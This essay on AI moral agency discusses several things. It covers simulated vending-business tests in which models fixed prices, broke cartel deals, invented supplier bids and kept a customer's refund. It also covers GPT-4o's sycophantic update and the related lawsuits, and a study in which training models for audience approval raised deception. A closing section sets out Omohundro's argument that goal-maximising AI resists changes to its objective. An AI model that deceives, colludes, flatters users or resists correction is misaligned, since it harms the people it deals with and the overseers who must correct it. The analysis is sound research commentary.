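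In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, so it had more opportunities to collude. Andon Labs points out that this doesn't fully explain the gap, because the proportion of Fable 5's emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

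In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, but press reports differ on which test produced it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) both attribute it to the Arena competition. But TechFeed, a Japanese technology site relaying a more detailed report, gives $11,181.87 as the average of five solo runs, which is how Andon Labs scores the solo test. Its separate Arena results are about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Opus 5 therefore seems to have come first in the solo test and second in the Arena. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also made up supplier bids.

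Sol, the Arena winner, broke a cartel that it had proposed. All three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch article that Reece (2026) quotes, Sol suggested that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14.

The cut makes sense if customers nearly always choose the cheapest machine, as they do in the Arena. Suppose 90 customers come each day. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each makes 30 × $0.65, or $19.50. A seller that charges $2.14 and gets every customer makes 90 × $0.64, or $57.60, until the others respond. The pricing programs in the earlier simulations learned that undercutting a competitor wasn't worth it. Sol had no such history with its competitors, and it had a written agreement listing what they would charge.

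Sol deceived the other sellers, but customers paid a cent less than they would have if it had kept its word. A promise to fix prices is also probably not one that anybody ought to keep. Someone who judged Sol's conduct carefully would object more to the proposal and the deceit than to the lower price.

### The shop in the office

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They told it to make a profit, but Anthropic reported that it lost money. Staff talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and it once claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie.

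According to Anthropic, a second phase with newer models and better tools mostly eliminated the loss-making weeks and added shops in New York and London. People could still manipulate the system. *Reality*, Latent Space's interview with Andon Labs' founders, discusses how a human briefly became the shop's chief executive through a rigged election. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project had led to AI-run stores and cafés by June 2026.

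The first shop's main fault was that it gave too much away, the opposite of Opus 4.6's fault. The comparison is weak because the models were a year apart and one of them dealt with colleagues who enjoyed teasing it. Still, it shows that an instruction to make a profit doesn't by itself make a language model ruthless. A shop that employs people and serves the public has more power over them than a vending machine has over Bonnie, so its owners have more reason to check how it treats its workers and customers.

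### What the models may have thought they were doing

Some of the models wrote as if they knew the business was a simulation. Opus 4.6 referred to "in-game time". Fable 5 considered not paying customers what it owed, on the grounds that they were "part of the simulation anyway". If a model believes Bonnie doesn't exist, keeping her refund is more like bluffing at poker than stealing.

Poker players, however, have all agreed to a game that allows bluffing, and nobody told the models that lying was allowed in theirs. The excuse also depends on the model correctly judging whether it is in a simulation. A real shop run by email looks much like a simulated one, and an agent that cheats whenever it thinks nobody real is involved will cheat real people whenever it misjudges this.

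The wording of the instruction matters too. An owner who tells a new manager to do "whatever it takes" usually doesn't mean fraud. Most managers would understand that, but the owner would deserve some blame for the few who didn't. A Harvard Business School study suggests that the phrase doesn't fully explain agents' misconduct, however. Researchers asked agents to maximise profits from a simulated vending business over a year, without telling them to cut legal corners, and still found a "broad pattern" of misconduct, according to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026).

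To separate the effect of the instruction from the models' own tendencies, researchers could run the same models through the same year with one added sentence telling them to deal honestly with everyone. If the misconduct stopped, the models would have been following their instructions too literally. An operator who left the sentence out would then have little excuse, because the burden of the precaution, in Learned Hand's terms, would be writing about ten words. If the misconduct continued, the fault would lie more with the people who trained the models, since some models acquire their goals from training rather than from instructions.

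### Knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway

In one run, Fable 5 wrote that fixing prices with competitors was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to another seller and wrote that this could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". Andon Labs says that Fable 5 rationalised misconduct more than any other model it had tested, even though Fable 5 openly wrote that the conduct was wrong.

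The model judges its choice but isn't stopped by the judgement, which looks like half of List's condition for moral agency. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can judge an act wrong and be unmoved by that judgement. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act wrong is moved at least a little not to do it. If someone says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal, they conclude that he doesn't really think so. R. M. Hare suggested in the 1950s that such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, meaning only that other people call stealing wrong. Externalists think that judging and caring are separate, so a person could know that stealing is wrong and not care.

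Externalists often cite psychopaths. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, found that psychopathic offenders judged a set of moral dilemmas much as other people did. James Blair had earlier found evidence to the contrary. When he asked prisoners whether various acts would still be wrong if no rule forbade them, psychopathic prisoners were worse at separating acts like hitting someone from breaches of convention. Perhaps they were condemning everything to look good. Later researchers told prisoners how many of the listed acts were of each kind, so that condemning everything wouldn't help, and those with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. The evidence suggests that many psychopaths can at least identify moral wrongs, though it can't show whether they understand them as other people do.

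Fable 5 doesn't fit this picture very well. Someone who doesn't care whether price-fixing is wrong doesn't need an excuse for it, yet the model kept making excuses. It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. A person who behaved like this would seem less like a psychopath than an ordinary businessman who wants to think well of himself. Andon Labs similarly suggests that models don't want to think of themselves as bad.

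A less flattering explanation is that the model was imitating moral talk. It learned to write from text by people, and people who are about to do something wrong often write that they know they shouldn't, then explain why it is all right this time. A program that continues text plausibly will produce both the scruple and the excuse, whether or not anything in it corresponds to either. On this view, the sentence about price-fixing didn't express a commitment of the model's own, so it would be a mistake to ask why the model didn't live up to it.

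A model's conduct can match its moral talk. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, wrote that "ethics and integrity matter more than short-term gains from collusion" and kept to what it called its honest strategy. Opus 4.8 also turned down some offers to collude, but in one case it gave the reason that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs concludes that Opus 4.8's good behaviour seemed to come from the prospect of bad consequences rather than from ethics.

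As with a company's ethics committee, the two motives lead to the same conduct as long as cheating is risky. Let $g$ be what an agent gains from a wrong, $q$ the chance that somebody finds out and $F$ what it then loses. An agent that responds only to consequences does the wrong whenever

$$g > qF$$

If the wrongness of the act also counts with the agent, it does the wrong only when

$$g > qF + m$$

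where $m$ is the gain it will give up simply because the act is wrong. Suppose a lie to a supplier would save $40, with a 10% chance that he finds out and withdraws a discount worth $500. The expected loss is $50, so both agents tell the truth and seem equally honest. If he has no way of finding out, the first agent lies. An agent whose $m$ is $60 still tells the truth.

Researchers could estimate $m$ by making a lie undetectable and raising the gain until the model tells it. In Bonnie's case Opus 4.6 kept $3.50, so its $m$ for cheating her was below $3.50, if it took her for a real customer. A high $m$ wouldn't prove that a model was acting on a moral judgement, because engineers could train a program to avoid certain acts without its having any view of them. Nor would a low one prove that its judgements were empty, since people regularly do what they believe to be wrong. It takes several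 tests together to tell these possibilities apart:

| Test | Judges but isn't moved | Imitates moral talk | Is moved, but weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present an unfamiliar wrong without words like "fraud" | recognises it and does it | often fails to recognise it | recognises it and sometimes refuses |
| Reword the scene but keep the facts | same verdict, same act | verdict and act both shift | mostly the same verdict and act |
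| Make the wrong undetectable and the gain tiny | does it | does what people in similar stories do | refuses |

*Artificial Persons* found consistency in frontier models' moral verdicts. For the second test, this is some evidence that the verdicts are not pure imitation, but it does not show whether they affect what the models do.

The first test might explain why Fable 5 refused insurance fraud but not price-fixing. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the act rather than how much harm it would do. Its trainers may instead have shown it many requests containing the word "fraud" and few disguised cartels. If so, the model would respond differently to the same insurance claim described without that word.

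### Whether the written reasoning explains the act

All of this assumes that a model's written reasoning reflects why it acts as it does. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints about the answer to exam questions. They found that a model can act on something its reasoning leaves out. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

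People are also unreliable when they explain their own choices. In an experiment from 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all of them denied that its position could have mattered. We still think shoppers can act for reasons, but we treat their explanations as evidence to check against what they do.

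That check is unusually easy for a language model, because it generates each step from text that includes its earlier written reasoning. Researchers can edit that reasoning and see what changes. Fish and colleagues did this with their pricing agents' plans, but nobody seems to have done the same with a moral sentence in Vending-Bench. Researchers could stop Fable 5's run just after it called price-fixing unethical, delete that sentence in half the copies and let all of them continue. If the copies that kept the sentence formed cartels less often, the judgement had some effect, even though Fable 5 still fixed prices in the run that Andon Labs reported; if both groups formed cartels equally often, it had none.

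That experiment still couldn't show that the sentence worked as a moral reason, because inserting "the auditor is coming on Tuesday" might also reduce cartels. Researchers would have to compare the two sentences in cases where being caught is impossible. The auditor's visit should then make no difference, while the wrongness of the act should matter as much as before.

Andon Labs' published excerpts can't replace such tests. They are striking because the company's staff picked them from runs of thousands of messages. In a short quotation, a model that wrote one sentence about ethics in a simulated year would look the same as Fable 5.

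### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that no result of this kind could make a program a moral agent. In *Moral zombies* (2021) she adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in the philosophers' sense, behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, so that when it burns its hand it shouts and pulls away without feeling pain. Véliz asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent, and argues that it couldn't:

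1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer for what it does.
2. To do that, it must value things and understand what it means to hurt someone.
3. Only a being that feels can value anything, and only a being that has felt pain understands what it is to cause it.
4. Algorithms feel nothing.
5. Algorithms are therefore not moral agents.

On Véliz's account, the values of a program that feels nothing are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. That accurately describes the feed, where a comment counted for three likes, and it fairly describes $m$ too. If Opus 4.6 had sent Bonnie her refund because honesty had a weight of $4, Véliz could reasonably say that it still hadn't cared about Bonnie.

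The argument depends mostly on its third step, which combines two claims. It seems true that someone who has never felt pain doesn't know what it is like. But a man who has never given birth can understand that it is wrong to deny pain relief to a woman in labour. Véliz could answer that the man has felt pain from other causes and can extend what he knows. This reply is fair but hard to test, because there are no people who have never felt anything.

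Pain also has little to do with many of the wrongs in the vending business. A supplier who gives a discount because of an invented quote may never find out or feel worse for it. To see what is wrong with lying to him, an agent has to understand that he is relying on what it says and wouldn't have agreed if he had known the truth. It isn't obvious that an agent must have suffered to understand this.

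The claim about valuing is the stronger of the two. Bonnie's refund matters to Bonnie, but if nothing matters to the model, it is hard to see how her interests could matter to it in the way they should matter to a moral agent. Psychopaths are a difficult case because they feel pain and value many things, yet other people's suffering moves them very little. They don't refute Véliz, who says only that feeling is necessary, but they do suggest that a moral agent needs concern for others, which feeling doesn't guarantee.

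Her critics disagree about whether concern itself requires feeling. Jen Semler argues in *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* that a being could meet the requirements for moral agency without having any experiences. One argument for this view is that recognising moral reasons and acting on them are abilities, and we find out whether someone has an ability by seeing what they can do. List's view of companies depends on a similar idea.

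Both sides would reach the same verdict on Opus 4.6's treatment of Bonnie. If the model's judgement had no effect on what it did, it fails the functional test as well as Véliz's. They would disagree about Sonnet 4.5, which wrote that integrity mattered more than profit and then behaved accordingly. If it would also behave that way in unfamiliar cases, when nobody could find out and the gain was large, defenders of a functional account would have to take it seriously as a moral agent, while Véliz would still call it a zombie.

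Brain injuries provide some evidence that feeling matters to morality, at least in people. Adults with damage to a region at the front of the brain that connects emotion with decisions often behave badly afterwards but can still say what is right. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Both patients lied and stole without apparent remorse, and reasoned about moral questions at a level typical of children. This suggests that people need working emotions to learn morality. But the evidence comes from two patients, neither of whom lacked feeling altogether, and it may not apply to language models, which learn about morality from billions of sentences instead of from a childhood.

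Véliz's position would look stronger if systems that seem to feel nothing kept failing in the same ways, for example by handling familiar wrongs well but missing new ones that anyone who had been hurt would notice. It would look weaker if such a system kept its word even when that meant a real loss, in cases unlike any it had trained on. Neither result would settle the matter. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a program feels anything, so a critic could always say that a well-behaved system must have some feeling. And a zombie, by definition, does whatever a feeling person would do, so no test of behaviour could show that it lacks moral understanding. The two sides would then be disagreeing about what it means to understand a wrong, which a longer vending machine test couldn't resolve.

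## Chatbots trained on approval, sales and votes

Andon Labs gave its models their goal in a written instruction. Developers can also train a goal into a language model by rewarding some of its replies more than others. The people who choose the reward may mean no harm and only want replies that users like.

### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, which some 500 million people were using every week. Users soon complained that it flattered them. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines that celebrated hunger. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions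 late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared on 29 April and said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed three days later and gave more detail. Engineers first train a model on examples of good replies. They then have it write its own replies, score these with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

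The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It did not publish the signals' weights. The training encouraged sycophancy even though OpenAI's written rules already discouraged it.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A man tells a chatbot that he will put his savings into selling ice sculptures by post. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the flattering reply wins whenever

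$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w$$

which is true once $w$ is above about 29%. Suppose one team adds user ratings with a weight of 15%, and another adds a different signal, also with a weight of 15%, that happens to favour flattery just as much. Each team tests its own change and finds that the frank reply still wins. With both changes the weight is 30%, and training favours the flattering reply. OpenAI's account is similar. It often tests adjustments separately before combining them, and each of these had looked beneficial by itself.

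A feed uses its weights every time it ranks posts, so an engineer can correct it by changing a number. A chatbot's reward shapes it during training. When the man asks about his ice sculptures, no program is predicting whether he will press thumbs-up, but the model has already learned to flatter, so engineers have to retrain it or go back to an older version.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automated tests of the update, including tests of its behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users, though the company also checked answers on subjects such as suicide. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert staff who talked to it said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy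 for a while, but no test before release measured it.

OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between the good results and the testers' impressions, and "decided to launch the model" because users had responded well. It called this the wrong decision but didn't name the people who made it.

The decision was less obviously wrong at the time. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, points out that models often seem odd, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that a developer may have hundreds of signals to check before a release. If a company stopped every launch that made a tester uneasy, it would release very little.

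But the trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then used their approval to check the result. If people tend to reward flattery, they would have liked the new model whether it had become more helpful or just more flattering. The testers' unease should have counted for more because they weren't judging the model by its popularity.

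Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat faults such as deception and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the measurements looked good. It said it would also add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations, and give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but someone who comes to depend on a chatbot that always agrees with him might be satisfied for years.

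### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have sued OpenAI over much worse harm. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. That August, his parents sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT helped to cause his death. According to court records cited in PolitiFact's *Chatbots' 'friend'-like qualities draw scrutiny*, ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had only met the version of him that Adam chose to show, but that it had seen everything and was still his friend.

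OpenAI denies this. It says that Adam showed risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke its terms, which forbid using it for self-harm. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* quotes the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, who replied that Adam had used it "in the very way it was programmed to act". The earlier risk factors could matter a great deal in deciding whether the chatbot caused the death. The breach of terms is a weak moral defence, because a company that knows some users will talk about suicide can't remove the danger by forbidding them to.

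Other suits followed. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates allege that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let his estate's suit continue alongside her estate's suit in state court on 13 April 2026. The judge decided only whether the two cases could run at once and did not rule on fault.

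In June the mother of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025 at 24, also sued. She blames the chatbot's design, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* reports that by then OpenAI faced at least 18 related suits in a coordinated California proceeding, and Florida had become the first state to sue it. On 16 October 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. No court appears to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths.

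The suits concern GPT-4o more generally, so OpenAI's account of the April update should not be read as an admission in these cases. Adam Raine died two weeks before the update, and Carrier, Soelberg and Adams died months after OpenAI had withdrawn it. But on 2 May 2025, before the other three died, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. If the families of the three who died that summer can show that flattery contributed to the deaths, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen such harm.

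### Rewarding models for winning an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a controlled experiment that came closer to training a model only on approval, which OpenAI had not set out to do. The title comes from a 2014 essay by Scott Alexander (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*). He used the name of Moloch, an ancient god said to have demanded the sacrifice of children, for competition that pushes everyone towards a worse result.

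El and Zou had two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to be persuasive but faithful to the source.

For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography. The examples include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member commented on the two versions and chose one. The researchers trained the models in two ways:

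- In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning it had written before it.
- In text feedback, the model did this and also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The audience saw only the two messages, not the product description, biography or article behind them. Voters therefore had no way to check a claim, and a false one could win votes. The chatbots were told to be honest, but no part of their reward depended on honesty.

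The researchers checked for harm by having GPT-4o answer a question about each message. For disinformation, the question was whether the message contained any figure that was missing from the source. One article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, and a trained model wrote that 80 people had died. This test would also flag a true figure that the model had remembered from elsewhere, and it would miss a lie that contained no figure. For sales, the question was about unfair or deceptive practices. For example, a trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, though the description didn't mention the material.

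### Small numbers behind large percentages

El and Zou report that sales rose 6.3% and deceptive marketing 14.0%; vote share rose 4.9% and disinformation 22.3%; and engagement rose 7.5% and disinformation 188.6%. The percentages for gains and harms measure different things. Each gain is how many percentage points the trained model scored above an even split with the untrained model. In the sales task, the trained model won 56.3% of the contests, but total sales couldn't rise because every simulated shopper had to buy one of two products.

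The harms are relative changes, which divide the increase by the starting rate. For disinformation on social media,

$$\frac{4.79\% - 1.66\%}{1.66\%} \approx 189\%$$

whereas the absolute change is 4.79 − 1.66, or about 3.1 percentage points.

| Task and harm | Trained model's win rate | Messages with the harm, before and after | Relative rise | Extra cases per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
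| Sales: deceptive marketing | 56.3% | 2.28% to 2.60% | 14.0% | 3 |
| Elections: disinformation | 54.9% | 5.70% to 6.97% | 22.3% | 13 |
| Elections: populist language | 54.9% | 26.69% to 30.01% | 12.5% | 33 |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% | 188.6% | 31 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 57.5% | 1.60% to 1.86% | 16.3% | 3 |

Measured in the same way as the harms, the sales gain from 50 to 56.3 would be about 12.5%. That is close to the 14.0% rise in deception, so the gap between the gain and the harm looks smaller. But a small absolute change still matters if a system writes enough. Across ten million posts, an extra 31 in every thousand would mean about 310,000 more with invented figures.

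The sales and election rows also combine results from different training runs. In the sales rows, Llama's 56.3% came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised its deceptive marketing by only 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise came from text feedback. The election rows pair Llama's win rate with Qwen's harms. Llama's own rise in election disinformation was larger, at 26.2%, so combining results didn't always make the harm look worse. Only the social media rows come from one model trained in one way.

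The sales result is fragile. The researchers averaged three runs of their check for harm, but in two of them the check flagged 2.54% of Llama's pitches both before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other run. The social media result is much steadier across runs, with rates between 1.56% and 1.76% before training and between 4.69% and 4.89% after it.

People checked 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts and agreed with 88. That is reassuring about clear cases, but it doesn't rule out a small rate of false alarms. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged one honest pitch in a hundred, about 10 of the 23 pitches per thousand that it flagged as deceptive before training would actually be honest.

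### Where the result did not hold

Llama invented fewer figures on social media after training. With text feedback, its rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it won slightly more contests. Qwen's rate of deceptive marketing rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with rejection fine-tuning, but its pitches did hardly any better than the untrained model's.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. Deceptive marketing rose by 18.0% on average and populist language by 19.3%, but election disinformation didn't change on average and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. The harm therefore depends a good deal on the model and on the audience it is trained to please.

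The researchers also showed real people pairs of product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, which closely matches the simulation. The statistics overstate the certainty because they treat each choice as independent, although only 38 people made them all. Still, the result suggests that the persuasiveness carried over to real people.

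The extra deception that the check caught explains little of the gain in sales. Training produced only about three more deceptive pitches per thousand, and even if all three had gone from winning half their contests to winning every one, they would have added less than 0.2 points to a gain of about 6. Under the same generous assumption, extra deception explains about 1.6 of the 7.5 points gained on social media. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as livelier writing, or from exaggerations that the check missed.

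This makes the word "bargain" misleading. It implies that the models gave up honesty in exchange for success, but on these figures a developer could probably discard every message with a detected falsehood and keep most of the gain. If so, a company that trains a model this way can't easily defend the falsehoods as necessary to stay competitive.

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested a related question and found weaker effects. Its model deceived 51% of the time when it had an incentive to. Training that rewarded business results produced no clear increase, though the estimates rose by up to 8 points and there may have been too little training to show an effect. Training that rewarded the same results but was directed at honesty reduced the rate to 40%. However, fine-tuning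 the model on conversations graded for deception raised the success rate of its lies from 41% to about 76% in one condition, even when the grading favoured honesty. Developers who reward honesty therefore also need to check whether the training has made the model better at lying.

A better measure of deception would help. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) compared five measures and found that belief misalignment, which concerns what the listener ends up believing, agreed best with human ratings. Counting falsehoods agreed less well, which makes sense because a salesman can mislead a customer without saying anything false.

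### Choosing a reward is a moral choice

When engineers added user ratings to ChatGPT's training, they were deciding, for hundreds of millions of people, how much a reply should please the user compared with being true or good for him. That is a moral decision, even if everyone involved meant well and the engineers probably saw it as a technical improvement. A head teacher makes the same kind of decision when she pays her staff by exam results.

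Ratings let users judge for themselves, and a developer who ignored them and trained the model on its own idea of what is good for people could fairly be accused of paternalism. But a thumbs-up records how someone felt about one reply, usually before they could tell whether the advice was good. Respecting people's judgement requires giving them the information they need, and the shoppers in El and Zou's experiment never saw the product description. A user's approval also doesn't show how a reply affects other people. If the allegations about Soelberg are true, ChatGPT's replies pleased him but endangered his mother.

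The users who pressed the button bear little of the blame. Each was reacting to a reply in a private conversation, and few would have thought they were voting on how the model should talk to everyone else.

Training on approval also makes it harder to tell whether a model could be a moral agent. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was wrong and then did it, so its conduct visibly conflicted with its stated judgement. A model rewarded for agreeing with people may learn to call a foolish plan good. Its stated judgement and conduct then match, because training has shaped both to please the user. To detect this, researchers would have to ask the model about the same plan while varying who seemed to want it approved.

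### When a harm becomes foreseeable

OpenAI had some warning before April 2025. Two years earlier, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, a rival developer, had found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* argues that training on thumbs ratings and user trials predictably produces sycophancy, and OpenAI's own discussions of the risk also suggest that the problem was predictable. The company may not have expected such an extreme result, but it had reason to test for sycophancy, and not doing so looks negligent.

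Developers who add user ratings to a model's reward now have much less excuse for repeating OpenAI's mistakes, because OpenAI has described them publicly. *Moloch's Bargain* gives a similar warning to companies that train models on sales or clicks, but the warning is weaker because the results were mixed. The study doesn't show that every such company will produce a dishonest model, but it does give them a reason to check. Checking takes little computation. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one or two hours on a single processor, and their test for invented figures consists of asking another model one question.

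### Who answers for a release

Responsibility for a release like the April update is divided among the people who chose the reward, those who designed and ran the tests, and those who approved the launch. The people who chose the reward could change the signal and its weight, and could have read the research on flattery, but they could also reasonably expect later tests to catch their mistakes. The testers who said that something felt off did much of what anyone could ask of them. The people who decided what to test bear more responsibility, because OpenAI had staff researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't included that work in its checks before release.

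The people who approved the launch had the most information and the most control. They knew of the testers' doubts and could have waited a week with little harm to the company. A mistake would reach hundreds of millions of people, so they probably deserve the largest share of the blame, though for poor judgement rather than malice.

Each group could also rely on another to find the fault, leaving nobody looking for it. The captain of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* assumed that his ship was ready because no one had told him otherwise, and OpenAI's managers launched a model that no one had explicitly called sycophantic. The company now says it will explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. That should help because somebody must then give the approval, and it would help more if outsiders could find out who gave it.

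The lawsuits may identify some of the people responsible. According to IBTimes UK, complaints filed in November 2025 allege that Altman brought forward GPT-4o's original May 2024 launch to beat Google by a day, which cut months of planned safety testing to a week. If the allegation is true, he bears much of the responsibility for what the testers missed.

In a small business, one person may choose the reward, run any tests and approve the result. They may also start from an open model such as Llama or Qwen, whose makers won't know what they do with it. Companies that provide training as a service have more control. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media tasks.

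## Whether a maximiser has reason to act morally, and what power changes

The feed, the pricing programs and the flattering chatbot all did harm in pursuit of a high score, so it is tempting to blame the fact that each had a single objective. But a classical utilitarian has a single objective too. Jeremy Bentham and his followers held that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, counting everyone's equally. If $h_i(o)$ is the happiness of person $i$ in outcome $o$, a utilitarian who is unsure what will happen should choose

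$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \sum_{i} h_i(o)$$

The feed does the same calculation as Bentham, but with minutes in place of total happiness. He may have been wrong about ethics, but he could judge his own acts right or wrong, and it would have been fair to blame him if he had stolen something.

Whether an agent has one objective also depends partly on how we describe it. Suppose a woman can rank all the outcomes open to her, which are finite in number, and her rankings never go round in a circle. We can then give each outcome a score so that she always chooses the highest available. Even a refusal to lie fits, as long as every outcome that involves a lie scores below every outcome that doesn't. The score summarises her choices, but she need not want a high score. She wants her children to be well and to keep her word. The feed differs because its engineers trained it to raise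 its score.

### What the objective contains, and who can question it

A better objective would improve the feed without bringing it any closer to being a moral agent. Suppose engineers could measure well-being perfectly and trained the feed to raise that instead of minutes. The woman at the start would get her sleep. But if a new manager changed the target back to minutes the next morning, the program would go back to showing her quarrels, and no part of it would register that anything had gone wrong.

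A bad objective doesn't rule out moral agency either. A miser who wants only money and cheats widows to get it is still a moral agent, which is why we blame him. A system's objective greatly affects how much harm it does, but doesn't determine whether it can do wrong.

The ability to question an objective is a better candidate. John Stuart Mill, whose father brought him up on Bentham's ideas, asked himself at twenty whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once. He realised he wouldn't, and was miserable for months. He remained a utilitarian, but came to think that people find happiness by aiming at something else, and that some pleasures are better in kind than others.

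Moral agency can't require doubting everything, though. Most decent people can't seriously doubt that torturing children is wrong, and they are no less fit to be held responsible. What matters is that Mill could assess his aim by something other than the aim itself, such as his own experience or the arguments of people who disagreed with him. A program that only maximises can assess a proposed new objective only by how well the change would score on the old one.

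Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of this kind would protect their goals from change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to play chess, which would resist being made to play checkers as well because it would then play less chess.

Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 games of chess this year, and its owner wants to change its objective so that it would play 500 games of chess and 500 of checkers. Its present objective counts only chess, so accepting the change scores 500 and refusing scores 1,000. If the owner threatens to switch the robot off for the year, and would do so with probability $p$ if it refused, refusing is worth an expected $1{,}000(1-p)$ games, and the robot does better to accept when $p$ is above one half. Self-Aware Systems describes similar exceptions,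 such as a defeated military system that would accept new goals if they preserved some of its old ones and the alternative was destruction.

People protect their values too. A utilitarian would refuse a pill that made her enjoy cruelty, because she would then cause more suffering. But she would listen to an argument that happiness isn't the only thing that matters, since she believes her theory only because she thinks it is true. The chess robot would treat the argument and the pill the same way, because either might reduce the number of games.

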